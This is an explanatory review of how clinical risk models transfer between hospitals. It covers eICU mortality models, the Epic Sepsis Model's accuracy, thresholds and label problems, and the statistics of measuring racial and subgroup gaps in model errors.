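Other studies have found that models transfer well, and most of this evidence comes from eICU. Johnson and colleagues trained a mortality model on half of their 46 hospitals, and its AUROC in cross-validation on those hospitals was 0.854. Its average AUROC at the held-out hospitals was lower, but they did not consider the drop large enough to make the model impractical.

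Individual hospitals differed much more, with AUROCs from 0.688 to 0.933. Some of this spread is chance. If every test hospital had a true AUROC of 0.85, 500 patients and 45 deaths, the 23 results would typically range from about 0.78 to 0.92. Chance could therefore largely explain the highest result, but the lowest probably reflects a real problem. Calibration also varied. The model predicted far too many deaths at one hospital, where observed deaths were 0.56 times the predicted number, and too few at another, where they were 1.43 times the predicted number.

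Two later studies looked for differences between groups of eICU hospitals. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) set out to test domain generalization algorithms by treating US regions as separate domains. According to Rockenschaub and colleagues, ordinary models already transferred so well between regions that the algorithms had little to improve. In 2022, Spathis and Hyland also struggled to find groups of eICU hospitals where models failed.

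Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that training on many hospitals explains these results. With around 150 hospitals in the training data, almost any new hospital will resemble at least one of them. Relying on a practice peculiar to one hospital, such as the calcium test, also improves a model's performance less when that hospital supplies only a small share of the patients. Their own results fit this explanation, since pooling just three databases avoided the worst drops in performance.

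Averaging is another likely reason for the regional results. Suppose hospitals' true AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.027, as Meirman and colleagues found for their mortality formula, and each region contains 40 hospitals. If hospitals that suit the model are no more common in one region than another, the regional averages will have a standard deviation of only 0.027/√40, or about 0.004. A study comparing regions would find almost no difference, even if individual hospitals ranged from 0.65 to 0.76. The null results are good evidence that US regions differ little on average, at least among hospitals in this telehealth programme in 2014 and 2015, but a model may still perform differently at hospitals within the same region.

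The eICU hospitals' records may also be unusually similar, because they come from one company's programme and reached researchers in one format. Johnson and colleagues used no information about treatments, which removed one way local habits could affect the model.

Training on more hospitals usually means training on more patients, and the studies so far do not separate the two effects. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, the model that beat the local one was trained on roughly ten times as many patients. A direct test would keep the number of training patients fixed, draw them from 1, 5, 20 and 100 eICU hospitals, and compare the average and spread of AUROC at hospitals not used for training.

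Training a model on data from many hospitals does not always make it work well at a new one. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care in the coming hours. The original models, built from a multi-institution database, had done very well on other patients from that database but did much worse at a single new site. Models built at that site with the same method and variables performed excellently. The paper's explanation is that a move to intensive care depends on free beds, nurses and local protocols as well as on how ill the child is. The same was true of hospital admission in the emergency department study. Death depends less on such decisions, which may be why the most encouraging results come from mortality models.

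## Checking a model already in use: the Epic Sepsis Model at different health systems

Sepsis cases are identified partly from doctors' orders, so a live model's alerts can change the outcome data used to test it. The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-studied example, and researchers have tested two versions of it at many US hospitals.

### Version 1

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. It was a regression formula, and Epic suggested setting the alert threshold between 5 and 8.

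In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations at their own hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one case of sepsis.

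Some of the disagreement came from how sepsis was defined. Epic had used billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic also replied that a higher threshold would reduce false positives, as reported in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It would, but the model would then have missed even more than 67% of cases, and changing the threshold does not change the AUROC.

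The number of alerts could also change quickly even when the threshold stayed the same. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, while the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker. But even if none of the patients who stayed away would have had an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, and Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

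A 2023 study examined why version 1 worked better at some hospitals than at others, using more than 800,000 encounters at nine networked hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several health conditions and more patients with cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, so the model might be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases. High rates of sepsis, multiple conditions and cancer tend to occur together at large referral hospitals, and nine hospitals are too few to separate their effects.

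The most damaging result for version 1 was about timing. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) scored 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations in three ways.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
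| Only those before the first sign of treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Having less information early in the stay also contributed to the lower AUROC. A simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders fell from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. Another hospital could publish a high AUROC for the same model by including scores from after sepsis began, as the first row shows.

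### Version 2 at four health systems

In 2022 Epic released version 2 of the model, which combines many small decision trees and lets each health system fine-tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

Wong and colleagues published the largest test of version 2 in February 2026, covering 227,091 encounters at four health systems. All four had fine-tuned the model beforehand and were using it for live alerts. Any given threshold catches a different share of cases at each system, so the team set each system's threshold to give 60% sensitivity and compared the other measures at that level.

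| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 1 tertiary | 1 tertiary | 6 academic and community | 1 safety-net |
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score giving 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
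| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases starting in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every system. Version 1 ran silently on the same patients and had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84.

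The new version also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the AUROCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no drop for Sepsis-3 at Mass General Brigham when they used only scores from before culture or antibiotic orders, but using only scores from before the first lactate order cut the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. The AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that this restriction also changed the mix of patients. Yang and colleagues warn that, because the mix can change, such a drop in AUROC cannot measure how much a model relies on clinicians' judgement. They add that a doctor may suspect sepsis before ordering anything, so a score from before the first order may still come after that suspicion.

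Since all four systems fine-tuned the model, their results don't show how it performs without that step. Tuttle and colleagues tested the general version around Boston and found an AUROC of 0.86, which is within the range of the four systems' results. This is encouraging for a hospital with too few patients for fine-tuning, but only a test of both versions on the same patients could show how much fine-tuning helps.

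### How many patients the model flags

At a sensitivity of 60%, the model created very different workloads at the four systems. Among 1,000 encounters at Michigan, 41 involve sepsis, and the model flags 60% of them, or about 25. It also flags 17% of the 959 without sepsis, or about 163, for a total of 188. The same calculation for 1,000 encounters at MetroHealth gives about 11 of 18 sepsis cases and 39 false alarms, for a total of 50.

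| Per 1,000 encounters | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters flagged | 188 | 151 | 79 | 50 |
| With sepsis | 25 | 38 | 21 | 11 |
| Without sepsis | 163 | 112 | 58 | 39 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 16 | 26 | 14 | 7 |

Michigan would have almost four times as many flagged patients as MetroHealth but only a little over twice as many true cases. The table counts each encounter once, so there would be more alerts if they repeated during a stay.

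A sepsis team with time to review 100 patients per 1,000 encounters could review every flagged patient at Emory or MetroHealth, but only about half of those at Michigan. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), which uses Epic sepsis scores from NewYork-Presbyterian, shows that when staff time is limited, a model with a higher AUROC can produce a less effective alert system. A hospital choosing between models should therefore compare them at the number of alerts its staff can handle.

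### What happens if a hospital copies another's threshold

If Michigan copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would flag fewer patients but catch less than 60% of its sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues don't report the exact sensitivity at that threshold, but if it fell to 40%, Michigan would catch about 16 of its 41 cases per 1,000 encounters instead of 25. Staff might welcome having fewer alerts without knowing that the model missed nine more patients with sepsis per 1,000 encounters.

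If MetroHealth used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would catch more cases but raise more false alarms. Each percentage point of specificity lost would add about ten false alarms per 1,000 encounters. If specificity fell to Michigan's 83%, false alarms would rise from 39 to 167 per 1,000.

Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for initial evaluation. That threshold would catch less than 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three systems. The score is not a percentage risk, and fine-tuning changes the model at each site, so there is no reason to expect a score of 25 to indicate the same risk everywhere. Each hospital needs to choose its threshold using data from its own patients.

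### Why the four systems may have differed

Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before or soon after arrival than sepsis that develops later in the stay. Emory and MetroHealth had higher AUROCs and more cases that started in the emergency department. Dutta and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they compared settings within one health system. The AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

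The two systems with lower AUROCs, Michigan and Oregon, contributed only tertiary hospitals, which treat more complex cases, and this fits the 2023 results for version 1. But the kind of visit may matter more than the type of hospital, since the AUROC at Mass General Brigham differed far more between discharged and admitted emergency patients than between community and academic hospitals. The median stay was 0.2 days at MetroHealth, 0.9 at Michigan and 1.25 at Oregon, so MetroHealth probably had many more short visits by people who were easy to identify as not having sepsis.

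Longer stays also give the model more chances to raise a false alarm. At one score every 15 minutes, the median of 93 scores per encounter at Michigan covers about 23 hours, while the median of 11 at MetroHealth covers less than three hours. Wong and colleagues found that, at both systems, 4% of individual scores not followed by sepsis within four hours were above the threshold. But over whole encounters, the model falsely flagged 17% of patients without sepsis at Michigan and 4% at MetroHealth. Length of stay could explain much of that difference, but not all of the gap in accuracy, because the AUROC for individual scores was also lower at Michigan (0.75 against 0.86).

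Third, Wong and colleagues suggest that missing blood counts may help explain the AUROC differences. Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour without a complete blood count, so the team excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour without one. This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. These exclusions probably aren't the main reason for the differences, because they removed 20% of cases at MetroHealth, which still had the highest AUROC.

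The exclusions affect patients more than they affect the AUROC. A hospital can't rely on the model to warn staff about the excluded cases, so it should count them as missed. Doing so lowers the 60% sensitivity to about 42% at Michigan, 48% at MetroHealth, 51% at Oregon and 54% at Emory. Faster blood tests might help Michigan more than a better algorithm.

Four systems are too few to separate these explanations. A better test would compare the systems' AUROCs in the same setting, such as emergency patients who were later admitted, and over the same number of hours.

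### What the fairness audit leaves open

Wong and colleagues also compared the model's AUROC by age, sex, race and ethnicity at each system. AUROC closely followed each group's sepsis rate, with no major deviations to suggest that the model performed better or worse for any group.

The audit did not report false negative rates at the alert threshold, so it does not show whether the model misses more cases in some groups. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical models, argues that missed sepsis cases, unlike extra false alarms, put a group at a time-critical risk of death.

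At the hospitals around Boston, the comparison by race, like the one by age, depended on which measure was used. The AUROC was 0.89 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients, but at a threshold of 25, the model missed 40% of sepsis cases among Black patients and 37% among White patients. Only 77 of the Black patients' stays involved sepsis, so the 95% margin of error for this three-point gap is about ±11 percentage points. The gap could easily be due to chance, but the data also can't rule out a gap of more than ten points.

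Two of the four systems, Emory and MetroHealth, had enough sepsis cases to estimate the difference in sensitivity between Black and White patients more precisely. Emory had 1,074 Black and 629 White patients with sepsis. At a sensitivity near 60%, the margin of error for the difference would be about ±5 points at Emory and similar at MetroHealth. It would be about ±13 points at Oregon, which had only 53 Black patients with sepsis.

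### When alerts change who counts as having the outcome

Alerts that lead to effective treatment can make a model look less accurate. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those flagged would deteriorate without extra treatment. Another 20 patients deteriorate without being flagged. The model's positive predictive value is 40%, and its sensitivity is 67% (40 of 60). If the alerts lead to treatment that prevents 20 of the flagged patients from deteriorating, the positive predictive value calculated from the records is only 20%, and the sensitivity is 50% (20 of 40).

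Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction:

true positive predictive value = observed value + (share of all patients whose outcome the alerts prevented ÷ share of patients flagged)

In the example, this is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40. Estimating how many outcomes the alerts prevented is difficult because it requires a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, with no important unmeasured differences between treated and untreated patients. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it does not yet apply to a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes. In the simulations, when alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% and the positive predictive value by about 65%, even though the model had not changed.

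Alerts can also make a sepsis model look better than it is by prompting the orders that Sepsis-3 requires. Suppose 20 of 100 flagged patients would have met the definition without the alerts. If the alerts prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for ten others whose organ problems have another cause, those ten also count as sepsis cases, and the positive predictive value rises from 20% to 30%.

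Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that it was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change after version 2 went live and all four systems had already used version 1 for alerts. Their argument is only partly reassuring. The earlier sepsis rates may already have included cases that version 1's alerts had prompted doctors to treat. New sepsis labels could also have offset cases that early treatment prevented, leaving the rate unchanged. The comparison between versions may also favour version 2, because staff saw its alerts while version 1 ran in the background.

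A silent test avoids these problems because staff do not see the scores the model calculates. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 this way and found an AUROC of 0.89, and Tuttle and colleagues found 0.86 in the same kind of test. Both fall within the range from the live systems, so label changes probably did not inflate the live results by much. But once a hospital relies on a model, a silent test means withholding alerts for some patients, which Ansari and colleagues consider ethically difficult. It is therefore best to run one before the model goes live.

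### Scoring by patient or by prediction

Tuttle and colleagues calculated AUROCs of 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction from the same 31,951 hospitalizations. For the by-patient AUROC, they used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay.

For the second, they took each patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They repeated this every hour, starting two hours after admission. They then calculated an AUROC for each hour and averaged them, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

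The two methods can give very different results for the same alert. Suppose a patient develops sepsis ten hours after admission, and the score is above the threshold only for the last two hours before onset. Evaluating by patient counts this as a success. But the model produced 32 scores in the eight hours before onset, and only eight were above the threshold, so evaluating each prediction separately gives a sensitivity of 25%.

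The positive predictive value also depended on the scoring method. It was 14.5% by patient (about six false alarms for each true one) and 4% by prediction (24 for each true one). Tuttle and colleagues argue that scoring by patient inflates performance, partly because patients without sepsis often go home quickly, after a median of 4.7 hours, and have little time to trigger a false alarm. The same method could make the model look worse at a hospital with longer stays, so differences in length of stay can distort comparisons between hospitals.

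Even two studies that both report scoring by prediction may not be comparable. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 and Tuttle and colleagues found 0.62, though both used an eight-hour window. Local training may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay. Most sepsis began in the first 12 hours, and scores were also highest soon after arrival. An AUROC that pools all hours is therefore higher partly because scores are higher early in the stay, but that pattern doesn't help a nurse decide which of two newly arrived patients to see first.

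The choice of method can change which hospital seems to do best. In the study by Wong and colleagues, Oregon had the highest positive predictive value when it was calculated by patient. But when each score was assessed separately for sepsis within four hours, staff there would need to evaluate 60 alerts to find one case, compared with 24 at Emory.

The model's measured sensitivity also depends on the time window. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 in two Houston emergency departments. Of 5,433 encounters with sepsis, 2,253 (41%) had an alert at some point, but only 550 (10%) had one in the six hours before sepsis began. The published six-hour sensitivity is 14.7% rather than 10% because the paper counted the other 1,703 sepsis encounters with an alert as not having sepsis.

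A hospital that mutes repeat alerts should test the model with the muting in place. Wong and colleagues found that muting alerts for eight hours after each one greatly reduced their number, though most of the remaining alerts were false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the per-prediction AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Many patients who later developed sepsis had triggered an alert too early, and the muting then blocked the alerts that would have come in time.

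## Measuring subgroup gaps at each hospital

The audit of the Epic Sepsis Model compared AUROC between patient groups but did not report the share of cases missed in each group. To find out whether a model fails one group more often than another, a hospital has to choose a measure that reflects the harm of concern, set a threshold and calculate the gap from its own patients' data. The calculation is simple, but the results are hard to interpret because most hospitals have few deaths or sepsis cases in their smaller patient groups.

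### Choosing the measure and the threshold

*KAISEN* works through three decisions that a risk score can guide. Discharge planners use a readmission score to decide who gets home visits and early follow-up. A false negative leaves a high-risk patient without that help, while a false positive uses some staff time, so the false negative rate matters most. It also matters most for sepsis, as long as models are compared at the same number of alarms, because any model can miss fewer cases by alerting more often. For mortality scores, the false positive rate in each group also matters, because doctors may use these scores when discussing the goals of treatment with families, and a false positive could start that conversation too early for a patient who would have survived.

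The right measure can also depend on the hospital. Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, give the example of a department where some racial groups wait longer for a bed. Equal calibration matters there because a score that is too low for one group would move that group's patients down the queue. A department more worried about sending sick people home would compare false negative rates. A model generally cannot equalise both calibration and false negative rates when admission rates differ between groups. They differed in the MIMIC-IV emergency data that Lett and colleagues used, where 39% of White patients' visits and 14% of Black patients' visits ended in admission.

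*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) shows how often error rates differ between groups with similar AUROCs, using 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. No model had a statistically significant race gap in AUROC at either hospital, but at a shared threshold, 107 had a significant race gap in false positive rates at one hospital and 54 did at the other. The median gap was 12 extra false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

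A team comparing subgroup gaps between hospitals can use the same risk threshold everywhere or flag the same share of patients at each hospital. A common threshold suits a treatment that makes sense above a certain risk, while a fixed share suits reviewers with fixed capacity. The two methods can give different gaps, so the team should choose between them before it sees any results.

### Calculating the gap at one hospital

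For false negative rates, the gap and its standard error are:

gap = p₁ − p₂

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/d₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/d₂]

Here p is the false negative rate in each group and d is the number of patients in that group who had the outcome.

Suppose 20 Black patients and 80 White patients die at a hospital, and the model misses 8 of the deaths among Black patients and 24 among White patients. The false negative rates are 40% and 30%, so the gap is +10 percentage points. Its standard error is 12 points. The 95% interval runs from about −14 to +34 points, so the model may miss a much larger share of deaths among Black patients than among White patients, or a somewhat smaller share.

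The sign of a gap shows which group the model serves worse, and it also affects the average across hospitals. Gaps of +10 and −10 average to zero, but their absolute values average to 10. Chance alone can therefore make the average absolute gap positive, even when the model serves both groups equally well at every hospital.

### Racial gaps at ten eICU hospitals

Singh and colleagues began research on how racial gaps change when a mortality model trained at one hospital is used at another. They prepared 70,126 stays from 179 eICU hospitals, then kept the ten hospitals with the most stays. The smallest of the ten had 1,631 stays, so they drew random samples of that size from every hospital. They trained a logistic regression at each hospital, tested it at the others, and repeated the process on 100 such samples.

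To measure the gaps, they combined African American, Hispanic and Asian patients into one minority group and put everyone else in a majority group. They set the threshold at the death rate of the hospital where they tested the model. They then pooled the hospitals into four US regions and repeated the analysis with 5,000 stays from each. The table gives medians, with the first and third quartiles in brackets.

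| Measure | Ten hospitals | Four regions |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.801 (0.778 to 0.832) | 0.804 (0.795 to 0.813) |
| Calibration slope | 0.853 (0.725 to 0.983) | 0.968 (0.904 to 1.018) |
| Absolute gap in false negative rate | 0.093 (0.046 to 0.168) | 0.040 (0.018 to 0.074) |
| Absolute gap in calibration slope | 0.159 (0.076 to 0.293) | 0.104 (0.050 to 0.167) |

Some models missed more deaths in the minority group and others missed more in the majority group, depending on the pair of hospitals. These gaps followed a different pattern from AUROC and calibration, and Singh and colleagues conclude that hospitals need to check the gaps separately.

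The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the training hospital. AUROC typically fell by 0.018 when a model was tested at a new hospital, but by 0.087 when the model came from the hospital with the most stays. That hospital also had a much lower death rate than the others.

Singh and colleagues then looked for differences in the data that might explain these results. In a statistical test, the distribution of patients' data differed between every pair of hospitals. They also ran a causal discovery algorithm, which uses correlations to suggest which variables affect others. It linked the hospital directly to age, race, three of the six vital signs and three of the six laboratory measures. It linked race directly to nine of the model's 14 inputs, four of which it also linked directly to the hospital.

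They infer that differences in clinical measurements between racial groups vary from hospital to hospital, so a model that learns one hospital's pattern treats the groups differently at another. That is plausible, but the analysis doesn't test it. The overall difference between two hospitals' data correlated only weakly with the loss of AUROC or calibration, and they did not check whether it predicted the racial gaps.

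### How much of the variation could be chance

Gaps of this size could arise by chance even if the models missed the same share of deaths in both groups at every hospital. If a sample of 1,631 stays included 100 deaths, 20 of them in the minority group, and the model missed 30% of deaths in each group, the standard error of the gap would be 0.11. The median absolute gap would then be 0.08 with no true gap at any hospital, compared with the observed median of 0.093. These values are illustrative, not counts from the paper, but the implied death rate of 6% is well within the range that Singh and colleagues report.

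With 5,000 stays and the same proportions, the standard error falls to 0.07 and the expected median is 0.04, close to the 0.040 observed for regions. Pooling the hospitals may therefore have reduced the gaps simply because each sample contained three times as many deaths.

The calculation is sensitive to the number of deaths in the minority group, which must have varied a great deal between the hospitals. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, recommend a correction that shows how much this matters:

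true variance = observed variance − average squared standard error

If the gaps follow a bell curve around zero, a median absolute gap of 0.093 implies an observed standard deviation of 0.138. The last column below applies the correction to this standard deviation.

| Assumed minority deaths, out of 100 | Standard error of the gap | Median absolute gap from chance alone | Implied standard deviation of true gaps |
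|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The results are therefore compatible both with no true gaps and with true gaps that often exceed eight percentage points, because the ten test hospitals had too few deaths to distinguish between these possibilities. This weakens the study as evidence that racial gaps vary between hospitals, or that models favour the minority group in some places and the majority group in others. It may also explain why the gaps did not track AUROC, since random errors in the two measures need not be correlated.

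The calculation does not show that the models were fair, and most of the other findings still hold. If the true AUROC were 0.80 everywhere, the middle half of AUROCs measured in samples with 100 deaths would fall between about 0.78 and 0.82. The observed range was wider, which implies that true AUROCs varied with a standard deviation of about 0.03, close to that of Meirman and colleagues' mortality formula.

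Singh and colleagues report a significance test for two of the regional gaps. Models from the Midwest and the Northeast, tested in the West, had gaps of 6.4 percentage points (95% range −7.7 to 17.4) and 8.1 percentage points (95% range −3.8 to 19.7), respectively. Both ranges included zero, yet a t-test on the subsamples gave a P value of 0.00001.

That test cannsupport the conclusion because a t-test assumes independent observations, and the subsamples came from the same database and shared many patients. Running 10,000 subsamples instead of 100 would make the P value far smaller without adding any patients. The smallest of the ten hospitals has only 1,631 stays, the size of one subsample, so all 100 of its test samples would be identical. Repeated subsampling shows how stable a result is within one dataset, but not whether it would hold for other patients.

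Even a proper bootstrap can mislead about how much performance varies between groups. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people, with a model whose true accuracy was 80% in every group. The true variance between groups was therefore zero, but ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for it never included zero. Subtracting the sampling error once did not fix this, because resampling adds further noise. Their method subtracts both sources of noise, and its intervals included the true value in 99.7% of simulations.

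A better analysis of the ten hospitals would calculate one signed gap per hospital for a given model, with a standard error based on that hospital's deaths. A random-effects model could then estimate the average gap and how much the true gaps vary between hospitals.

### Severity scores by ethnicity

Sarkar and colleagues had far more patients, because they pooled all the eligible eICU hospitals instead of comparing them. They tested scores that intensive-care units use to measure how ill patients are. In eICU they tested APACHE IVa, which uses 142 variables, including diagnosis and chronic conditions, and in MIMIC-III they tested OASIS, which uses ten variables and doesn't include diagnosis or chronic conditions.

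They checked calibration by dividing the actual number of deaths by the number the score predicted. A ratio below 1 means the score predicted too many deaths.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APACHE IVa in eICU: AUROC | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| APACHE IVa in eICU: observed ÷ predicted deaths | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| OASIS in MIMIC-III: AUROC | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
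| OASIS in MIMIC-III: observed ÷ predicted deaths | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

AUROC showed no worrying gap for Black or Hispanic patients, and in eICU it was highest for Hispanic patients. However, calibration was worst for these two groups, because both scores overestimated their mortality the most. The scores overestimated mortality in every group, which is common when a score is older than the care the patients received.

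Relative to White patients, the ratio for Hispanic patients was 4% lower in eICU and 21% lower in MIMIC-III. Both the score and the hospitals differed between the two datasets, so this comparison can't establish that the gap is larger in Boston than in the rest of the country. The difference between the two gaps could come from OASIS lacking information on diagnosis and chronic illness.

Sarkar and colleagues tested one score, SOFA, in both eICU and MIMIC-III. SOFA rates the failure of six organ systems. At several score levels in both databases, Black patients died less often than White patients with the same score. This makes it less likely that the result for Black patients comes from the choice of score. But SOFA does not produce a predicted risk, so it cannot be used to compare the ratio of observed to predicted deaths between databases.

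The harm from this error depends on how a hospital uses the score. An alert that overestimates risk for Black patients will miss fewer of their deaths and raise more false alarms. During the COVID-19 pandemic, however, guidelines from New York and Michigan proposed SOFA cut-offs for deciding who would receive or keep intensive care. Under those guidelines, overestimating a patient's risk of death could have led a hospital to withhold or withdraw treatment.

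Sarkar and colleagues could not explain the pattern, but they suggest that the scores may count long-standing abnormal results, such as high creatinine from chronic kidney disease, as signs of acute illness. All of the data are more than ten years old. The eICU figures also mix gaps within hospitals with differences between hospitals.

### A benchmark model in Boston and at Stanford

In *Peeking into a black box*, Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022) tested a neural network that predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive-care data. Dozens of teams had used this model as a benchmark for new methods on MIMIC-III. Röösli and colleagues tested it on MIMIC-III patients from Boston, then on 6,407 intensive-care stays at Stanford from 2014 to 2019. They also retrained it on Stanford data to provide a local model for comparison.

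| | Boston model in Boston | Boston model at Stanford | Stanford model at Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.861 | 0.827 | 0.872 |
| Deaths missed at a 50% threshold | 75% | 81% | 82% |
| Black compared with White patients | Worse | Worse | Much worse |
| Medicaid compared with privately insured patients | Worse | No clear difference | Worse |

The last two rows summarise AUROC and AUPRC. Each hospital's own model performed worse for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, but the Boston model did not when it was used at Stanford. Teams that each audited only one of these three combinations of model and hospital could have reached opposite conclusions about insurance.

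All three results showed a gap for Black patients, but they are weaker evidence than their agreement suggests. Stanford had 354 stays by Black patients, about 33 of which ended in death. With that many deaths, an AUROC near 0.75 has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.10, and the retrained model's test set was much smaller. Part of the AUPRC gap in Boston is due to the lower death rate among Black patients (9.7%, compared with 11.3% for White patients), because AUPRC tends to fall with the death rate. Röösli and colleagues treat the lower death rate as an advantage for Black patients, but for AUPRC it is a disadvantage.

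The paper attributes the high share of missed deaths to the rarity of death in the data. The 50% threshold is a simpler explanation. At that threshold, the model flagged about 5% of Boston patients, while 11.6% died. Even if every flagged patient had died, the model would have missed more than half of the deaths. A unit that wanted to identify most of the patients who would die would use a lower threshold, and the gaps in false negative rates could be quite different at that threshold.

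Retraining at Stanford raised the overall AUROC but did not help Black patients. A larger study, *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, had a similar result. It compares training methods on MIMIC-III, eICU and Stanford data, including training a separate model for each group, balancing the groups, and favouring whichever group the model performs worst on. For predicting deaths in intensive care, ordinary training on all patients gave the best results for every group.

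Adding patients from other hospitals to the training data also has unpredictable effects. For each of 12 eICU hospitals, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and then added 1,000 from another hospital. At one hospital, adding data from any other source made the model more accurate for White and Black patients but less accurate for patients in the "other" category. Choosing the source with the most patients from the target group did not reliably help that group. However, each test used only 400 patients, so a group that made up 10% of them had about 40, and some of the changes in accuracy are probably due to chance.

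### Intersecting groups

A model may work equally well for men and women, and for Black and White patients, but badly for Black women. Checking such combinations is called intersectional analysis, and it divides already small groups into smaller ones.

*Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) divided 4,400 MIMIC-IV test stays by ethnicity, gender and insurance into 30 groups, with a median of about 45 patients and five deaths per group. The main analysis included only groups with at least 100 patients and five deaths.

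The model flagged 81% of the Black patients who died. It flagged 17 of the 18 who were women on Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65, but only 2 of the 5 who were women in the "other" insurance category. The 95% intervals for these two sensitivities are roughly 74% to 99% and 12% to 77%. If a team had chosen these two groups in advance, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But 30 groups form 435 pairs, so finding a few such differences by chance would not be surprising.

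Al Noman and colleagues argue that larger groups also differ, but the evidence is mixed. Among White patients, sensitivity ranged from 68% to 78% across four groups with 41 to 101 deaths each, which is no more variation than chance would produce. The false positive rates are stronger evidence because there were far more survivors than deaths. Among patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other", the model wrongly flagged 35% of survivors on Medicare and 23% of those with "other" insurance. The margin of error for this gap is about ±8 points. Age could explain the gap, because Medicare patients are older and tend to have higher predicted risks.

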